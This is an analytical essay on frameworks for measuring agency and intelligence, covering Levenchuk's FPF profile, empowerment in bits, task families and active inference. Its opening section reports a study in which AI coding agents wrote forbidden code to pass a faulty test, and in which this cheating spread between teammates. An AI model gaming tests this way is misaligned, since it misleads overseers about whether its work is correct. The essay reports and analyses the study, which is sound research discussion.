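Gathering fresh evidence about a group is worthwhile because its members' profiles can be a poor guide to what it will do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, but some cheated by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, whose members could open a file showing which of their teammates' earlier submissions had passed, 33% cheated in the first round.

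Vaid traced that jump to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents that any code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. The file was empty in the first round, so the agents had nothing to copy from each other. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A rate measured under one set of instructions did not carry over to another, which supports Levenchuk's insistence on stating the context.

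Teammates did influence agents that could see them cheat. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

A rough calculation shows how a forecast based on individual behavior can underestimate cheating in a team. Take a team of 16 in which each member, judged alone, cheats 7% of the time. Adding up these individual rates gives about one cheater per round. But the chance that at least one of an agent's 15 teammates cheats in the first round is 66%. If 94% of the agents who see a cheat then follow it, and the others still cheat 7% of the time, the expected share of agents who cheat in the second round is about 65%, nine times the individual rate. This is only an illustration, because the 7% and 94% rates come from different experiments.

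FPF's profile would have missed this even with perfect measurements. None of the five characteristics covers whether an agent follows the rules, and an agent that decides to cheat and succeeds would score well on reliability. Vaid's teams also might well not count as agents under A.13, which requires a coordination method. They shared a file, but that is hardly a supervisor or a method of dividing up work. Someone who followed the pattern would then assess the members one by one and miss their effect on each other.

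### The thermostat and the missing definitions

Levenchuk rates the thermostat's boundary maintenance as high because it "maintains temp". But the definition concerns the system's own integrity, and a thermostat does nothing to preserve itself. The DevOps team gets its high rating for maintaining "velocity", its pace of work, which is also a matter of performance rather than integrity.

This slip matters because only boundary maintenance separates grade 1 from grade 0. Read strictly, the definition puts the thermostat in grade 0 with the rock. But Levenchuk also describes the characteristic as "How robust is it?", and by that standard a rock should score higher than most electronics.

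FPF's example of the regulated plant suggests a fix. If the system is the whole heated house, including the heater and the rooms, its temperature is one of its own conditions, and keeping it steady is maintenance. But then the agent is the house, and the grade depends on where the modeler draws the boundary.

FPF does not explain how to measure agency, though measurement might settle such cases. A.13 refers to another pattern, C.9 (*Agency‑CHR*), for the formal definitions of the five characteristics, but Levenchuk has yet to write C.9. He listed it as a draft in September 2025. FPF's *Table of Content* for June 2026 lists it as "Planned", along with the measurement kit it is supposed to build on. The page for C.9 has five keywords but no units, scales or test procedures. FPF has a finished pattern with general rules for defining a measure, but C.9 would have to apply those rules to agency.

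Levenchuk gives a "high" predictive horizon both to a cruise control that predicts traffic and to a team that plans its work in sprints. The first looks ahead by seconds or minutes and the second by weeks, so "high" can only mean high for that kind of system, and nobody can use it to compare the two. He says the profile makes claims about agency falsifiable. So far, people who use it have to present evidence, which is useful, but they still can't tell what result would prove them wrong.

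### Grades and moral responsibility

The checklist in A.13 doesn't allow grades in formal reasoning, which may use only the full profile. Yet the same pattern says that the grade helps determine a system's moral responsibility and accountability, and refers to D.2, FPF's framework for ethics at different scales. The pattern on new wholes is similarly inconsistent, since it lets modelers set the agency threshold as a grade.

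D.2 would be the natural place to resolve the conflict, but Levenchuk listed it as a stub in September 2025. By mid-2026 the pages for three of its parts, *Local-Agent Ethics*, *Group-Ethics Standards* and *Planetary-Scale Precaution*, still contained only keywords such as "duties" and "veto". FPF's ethics part does contain a finished pattern, *Bias-Audit & Ethical Assurance*, but it deals with hidden biases in requirements and data.

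A crude number can do the most damage when people use it to assign blame. So although one could argue that the two statements don't strictly conflict, because assigning responsibility isn't formal reasoning, I see no comfort in that for anyone harmed by a machine.

An autonomous research system and a DevOps team are both grade 4, but only the team has members who can be held responsible for what they did. A company could use its product's high grade to shift blame onto the product.

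FPF already has a better tool, its finished pattern for commitments, which records who must do what, within what limits and for how long. Whoever agreed to check a coding agent's work could then be responsible for the agent's mistakes, whatever its grade.

### Counting an agent's options in bits

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a measure of agency that does have a unit. Friston is one of the co-authors. They use *empowerment*, which is the most information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it observes next:

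Empowerment = max I(A; O)

Here I(A; O) is the mutual information between the action A and the next observation O, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices. If an agent can reliably bring about n distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ n bits. Actions with the same effects count as one.

Their example is a maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it cannot leave and keeps getting whatever it found there.

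- At the start, left and right offer the same even odds of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options, to gamble or to visit the cue. Its empowerment is 1 bit.
- Once it has gambled, nothing it does makes any difference, and its empowerment is 0.
- After the cue, it knows that one arm means cheese and the other a shock, and it can also stay with the cue. Three distinct outcomes give log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

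Wilson and colleagues call these intermediate, low and high agency. Their agent plans only one step ahead, but it visits the cue first because expected free energy includes the value of the one bit of information available there. The measure thus rewards curiosity, which FPF's profile omits, and shows how learning something can increase an agent's control.

But the three values describe the same agent at different moments. An agent that gambled and won the cheese has an empowerment of 0, though it can plan and learn as well as before. An elevator that can stop at any of 32 floors has an empowerment of 5 bits, over three times the maze agent's highest value, though it doesn't plan or learn.

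The result also depends on which observations count as different. In the version of the maze included in pymdp, a software library for active inference, each observation combines position, reward and context. Every action then leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment starts at its maximum and the cue can't raise it. Wilson and colleagues designed a smaller maze to avoid this, and suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about.

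Preferences complicate the measure in another way, because it assumes that the agent is free to choose any action. A soccer player in front of an open goal could kick the ball anywhere but will shoot. Wilson and colleagues point out that if we count only what an agent would actually do, an agent that loves cheese always scores 0.

They conclude that as empowerment rises, governance must shift from external constraints to shaping the agent's preferences. The maze provides no evidence for this, since nobody tried to control the agent in it. A locked door restrains even a highly empowered agent by reducing its empowerment.

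For a coding agent, a raw count of outcomes would be nearly useless, because almost every command it types puts different text on the screen. FPF requires a stated context, which could help by making the assessor decide in advance which outcomes matter. Suppose these are whether the tests pass, whether the change is reversible and whether it affects live data. An agent that could reliably produce all eight combinations would have an empowerment of 3 bits, and removing its access to live data would reduce that to 2 bits.

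## Intelligence as learning new kinds of task, and what follows for AGI

A coding agent with an empowerment of 3 bits may still be unable to solve a kind of problem it has never seen. Levenchuk treats such problems as the real test of intelligence, and his "intellect stack" is meant to prepare people for them.

### Sixteen practices for unfamiliar problems

According to the abstract of the 2023 Analyst Days talk *Intellect stack for engineers and managers*, intelligence is the skill of solving problems, and the talk is for people whose problems aren't in their textbooks. The abstract doesn't name the speaker, but Levenchuk spoke on the same subject at SQA Days that year. The school's course text, Aisystant's *Intellect Stack and Self-Development Stack*, lists the same sixteen practices and doesn't name an author either. So the idea is Levenchuk's, though a colleague may have written the course's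 explanation of it.

The abstract's main claim is that people start life with roughly equal intelligence, at least "if compared, for example, to cats", and that education produces the large differences we see later. The comparison with cats is weak support, because two newborns could look alike next to a cat and still differ by enough to matter at work thirty years later. The abstract then contrasts a "jungle native" with a systems engineer at a unicorn, a startup worth over a billion dollars, as though the engineer were smarter. But the engineer would be the slower learner in the rainforest, so which of them seems smarter depends on the problems they are given.

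Aisystant calls the sixteen practices *transdisciplines* because each supplies concepts to many other fields, as mathematics does to physics and chemistry. Systems engineering is at the top of the list, and conceptualization, the forming of new concepts, is at the bottom. Explaining the higher ones requires knowledge of the lower ones, although according to the course the order is approximate and the "stack" is really a lattice.

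Suppose a programmer has to find out why freight cars leave a rail depot late. She knows nothing about railways, but three of the practices give her somewhere to begin:

- Ontology prompts her to ask what kinds of thing there are. She finds that the staff use "train" both for a set of cars and for a slot in the timetable, so a train can be "late" in two ways.
- Semantics, the study of how signs relate to what they stand for, makes her check whether a car marked "loaded" in the database is actually loaded.
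- Composure, which here means control of one's attention, keeps her on the original question when the depot manager would rather talk about new software.

According to the course, all this helps her find and learn the theories she needs to run a railway, though it does not include those theories. Studying an applied subject such as accounting, the course claims, would not develop this ability. A footnote qualifies that claim by adding that solving many new problems also makes intellect more likely to grow.

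Alongside the stack, the school teaches practices for the role of learner, including slow reading, thinking through writing, thinking by speaking and shaping one's environment. The programmer might write down her explanation for the delays, read it back and find that it accounts for late departures on weekdays but not on Sundays. She could hardly have held the whole explanation in her head while checking it. Supporters of extended cognition would say the page is part of her thinking. For the depot's purposes, it hardly matters whether they are right, as long as nobody assumes she has the same ability when she can't write.

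Neither text offers data on whether the training works. Psychologists have often found that practice at one kind of mental task does little for dissimilar ones, which is a reason to doubt courses in general thinking skills. On the other hand, years of schooling do seem to raise scores on intelligence tests. The school could test its own course by randomly assigning some students to the stack and others to the same number of hours of accounting, then timing how long each group takes to do useful work in an unfamiliar industry.

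### From a strong intellect to a task family

Levenchuk already has the measure that such a trial would need. It is in FPF's *The Agential Role & Agency Spectrum*, the pattern A.13 that defines the agency profile. A *task family* is a declared group of related tasks on which somebody assesses a system's ability. When a system moves to a new one, Levenchuk wants us to describe it as acquiring a specialization, rather than as becoming "more generally intelligent in the abstract". The quantity of interest is the time it takes to become usable. To state that time, an assessor has to fix several things first:

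- the task family and the work the system is supposed to produce
- the score at which its work counts as usable
- the *adaptation budget*, which is what it may spend on learning
- where the evidence comes from and how recent it is

The following figures are invented. A parcel company wants to automate its damage claims and tries two systems. System A has already been trained on a lot of text about parcels and complaints. System B starts with little knowledge but revises its model quickly. After each period of practice, the company tests both on 200 claims that neither has seen.

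| Hours of practice | System A, claims handled correctly | System B, claims handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 40% |
| 2 | 86% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 83% |
| 8 | 89% | 92% |

If 85% is good enough and the budget is four hours, A is usable after two hours and B fails. If the company needs 90% and can wait eight hours, B succeeds and A fails. Neither result makes one system more intelligent. The second result is also less certain, because A's score of 89% on 200 claims has a standard error of about two points, so A could have missed the threshold by bad luck.

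Testing A on damage claims, or on any other single task family, can't show whether it is AGI in the usual sense of a machine able to do most intellectual work that people do. The company can say that A reaches 85% on this work within two hours, and it can then run the same test on route planning or payroll. This is clearly more useful to a buyer than asking "Is it AGI yet?", which never helped anyone decide whether to let a system handle claims.

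But the AGI question is about breadth, which FPF explicitly sets aside. Suppose an assessor draws 100 task families at random from a long list of office jobs, and A becomes usable within a day on 93 of them while B does so on 12. Anyone planning for the future of office work would want to know that A is far more general than B, but Levenchuk's wording would leave them with 93 separate specializations. His method doesn't prevent an assessor from adding them up, and the total would be meaningful as long as the list and the sampling were public. The risk is that readers mistake a sensible rule against imprecise claims for a proof that general ability doesn't exist.

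Safety raises a harder problem, because a declared task family is one that somebody has already thought of. If a system can quickly learn to do things that nobody thought to test, its results on the declared list will be reassuring only because the list leaves those things out. Levenchuk allows assessors to add newly discovered task families, including ones that have little in common with human work, if they specify the evidence and how long it stays valid, but someone has to discover those families first.

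François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a related definition in 2019. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* summarizes it as "skill-acquisition efficiency on unknown tasks". He and Levenchuk both care more about how fast a system learns than how many skills it has, but Chollet's definition specifies that the tasks are unknown. If the parcel company announces its task family a year ahead, A's developer can train A on damage claims all year, and A will then seem to learn them in minutes. A test on unknown tasks prevents this, at least until the tasks leak. Levenchuk's requirement to record where the evidence came from would help expose the extra training, but only if the developer disclosed it.

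The intellect stack is closer to Chollet's definition than to FPF. Aisystant promises that a strong intellect lets people master unfamiliar theories much faster, but it doesn't name the theories. This is very nearly the kind of claim that users of FPF are supposed to avoid. A school that followed FPF would have to tell applicants something like "graduates learn to analyze a logistics company in three weeks instead of five," which is less appealing but specific enough to hold the school to.

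Task families are a way of reporting what AI can do, not of forecasting it. Neither A.13 nor the course text contains a date for AGI, a view on whether larger language models will get there, or an estimate of the danger. Levenchuk shows something of how he regards language models in a 2025 blog post, *Новая Gemini 2.5 pro обо мне, любимом* (roughly, "The new Gemini 2.5 Pro on my beloved self"), which reproduces the answer Google's model gave when he asked who he was. He is pleased that a large model finally has some information about him instead of inventing a career in soccer, and amused that its reasoning led it to make him sound more important. He is unsure which verb describes what such models do with facts about him, and tries "compute" because "say" seems wrong to him. He also rules out flattery, because the model would first have had to guess who was asking. The post is a joke about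 his own reputation and doesn't discuss AGI, scaling or risk, so it shouldn't be read as a position on them.

### Do goals come from beliefs?

Many arguments about the danger of AGI start from its goals, so it matters whether goals are basic. In slides from 2023, Roman Leventov credits an ailev post with the view that agents act from their beliefs and that goals are by-products. Levenchuk may have put this with more qualifications than Leventov's summary does.

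The technician example shows why the idea is attractive. While the technician suspects a fault, repairing the machine is a sensible aim. Once an inspection shows that the machine is sound, a repair would change nothing, so the technician drops the aim. The technician has changed a belief but kept the same preferences. Most of what we call goals at work are like this. People want to hire an accountant or replace a pump because of what they think is true, and they stop wanting to when they learn otherwise.

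A saboteur might agree with the technician about every fact, including the chance of a fault and the reliability of the alarm, but prefer a broken machine. The two will do opposite things because their preferences differ, even though their beliefs about the machine are the same. Active inference treats preferences as expectations, so one can call them beliefs too. Agents then act only from beliefs, but only because "beliefs" now includes preferences such as the saboteur's wish to break the machine.

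In their paper on intentional behavior, Friston and colleagues give goals a larger role than the slogan suggests. Their intentional agent takes as input an end state to reach and works backward from it, ruling out moves that would make it unreachable. They tried this on small problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a pile of disks from one peg to another.

An outside observer can also learn more from goals than from beliefs when those who lack the goals don't last. We may not know what a poker player believes about the other hands, but a player who doesn't try to win chips will soon be out of the game. The same is true of firms in a competitive market, which is a difficulty for a theory that Levenchuk wants to apply to companies.

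Leventov draws his own conclusion, not Levenchuk's, about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He argues that agreement on goals is futile without agreement on how to form beliefs and on ethics. His point about beliefs is persuasive, because a doctor and a medical AI may both want to save a patient and still recommend opposite treatments if they disagree about whether a drug works. But agreement about the facts gives no protection on its own, since a swindler and a bank's fraud department can have exactly the same beliefs about how a swindle works. The protection people used to expect from shared goals must then come from shared ethics, which doesn't give an engineer much more help in building the system.

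### Networks of curious agents

In a white paper first released in 2022, Friston and a large group of co-authors, several of them at the AI company VERSES, argued that superintelligence, and probably AGI as well, would require an understanding of collective intelligence. They questioned the usual picture in which a machine progresses from narrow skills to general ones and then surpasses humans. They proposed an ecosystem of people and artificial agents built on active inference. Each agent would have its own generative model, seek information that reduces its uncertainty, and share beliefs with the others.

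Sharing beliefs is harder than it sounds. Suppose two technicians watch the same machine, each with a separate alarm of the kind described earlier, and both alarms go off. (Assume that the alarms err independently of each other.) Each technician alone would put the chance of a fault at one third. An alarm is 4.5 times as likely to sound when the machine is faulty, so the original odds of 1 to 9 become

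1/9 × 4.5 × 4.5 = 2.25

which is a probability of 69%. If both technicians heard the *same* alarm, however, the right answer is still one third, and pooling their beliefs in this way would more than double it. A network of agents therefore has to keep track of where each belief came from. Without that, agents that repeat one another's reports will grow more and more certain of something that only one of them observed.

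Alex Vyatkin, who helped bring active inference to Levenchuk's school, makes a similar case to software developers. In slides for a machine learning conference, Vyatkin (2026) recommends active inference for "true agency" and for teams that coordinate through shared world models "without central control". The double-counted alarm is one reason to be careful about using it for such teams. Vaid's experiments suggest another, since the agents learned to cheat from each other through only a shared file.

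VERSES's best-known recent result is a single agent that learns simple video games within 10,000 steps of play, with far fewer parameters than the usual deep learning systems. Conor Heins and colleagues, including Friston, presented it in *AXIOM* (2025). The agent has a built-in assumption that a scene consists of objects that move and collide, and it adds to its model as it meets new kinds of event. AXIOM was an advance because earlier active inference models were mostly handmade for one task, as Heins's team acknowledged. In FPF's terms, the agent becomes usable very quickly on one task family. But its built-in assumption helps most in games full of moving objects, so its success there is weak evidence that the same design could learn contract law.

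Developers train language models to predict text and then reward them for good answers, without giving them an explicit calculation of expected free energy. If such a model proved good at choosing informative experiments, it might be behaving as active inference recommends, but its builders would not have needed the theory to build it. They also would not have needed a network of agents sharing beliefs if one model made the choices. If the model chose badly, that would not be evidence that AXIOM could do better.

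### A description of agents and a design for them

The claim that active inference can *describe* any agent, including a language model with tools, is easily confused with the claim that AGI *needs* active inference as its design. Such a design would have an explicit generative model, explicit beliefs and a procedure that ranks plans by expected free energy.

The first does not support the second. A thrown ball follows the path given by the principle of least action without calculating it, and a catapult doesn't need a device that calculates it either. Similarly, a language model could act as if it were reducing its expected free energy without containing anything that computes it. Vyatkin's phrase "true agency" blurs the two. If active inference describes every agent, then a coding agent built on a language model has as much true agency as any other. If he means that agents designed his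 way work better, he is making an engineering claim that needs results to support it.

There are still good reasons to build some machines with this design, even if the first AGI turns out to be a language model. An engineer can open an explicit generative model and inspect the agent's beliefs, which is difficult with the billions of numbers in a language model. An agent that represents its uncertainty could ask for help when it is unsure. A system that learns from a few thousand examples would be valuable wherever data are scarce.

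Levenchuk's measure could test the stronger claim. An assessor would give an active inference agent and a language-model agent the same unfamiliar task families, thresholds and budgets, and record how long each took to become usable. If the active inference agent were consistently faster on tasks nobody had prepared it for, that would be strong evidence for its design. A useful follow-up would be to rerun that agent without the part of its objective that rewards gaining information. If it did just as well, curiosity was not the reason for its success. If it did worse, that would be evidence for rewarding curiosity, which designers of reinforcement learning systems can also do by adding a bonus for exploration.
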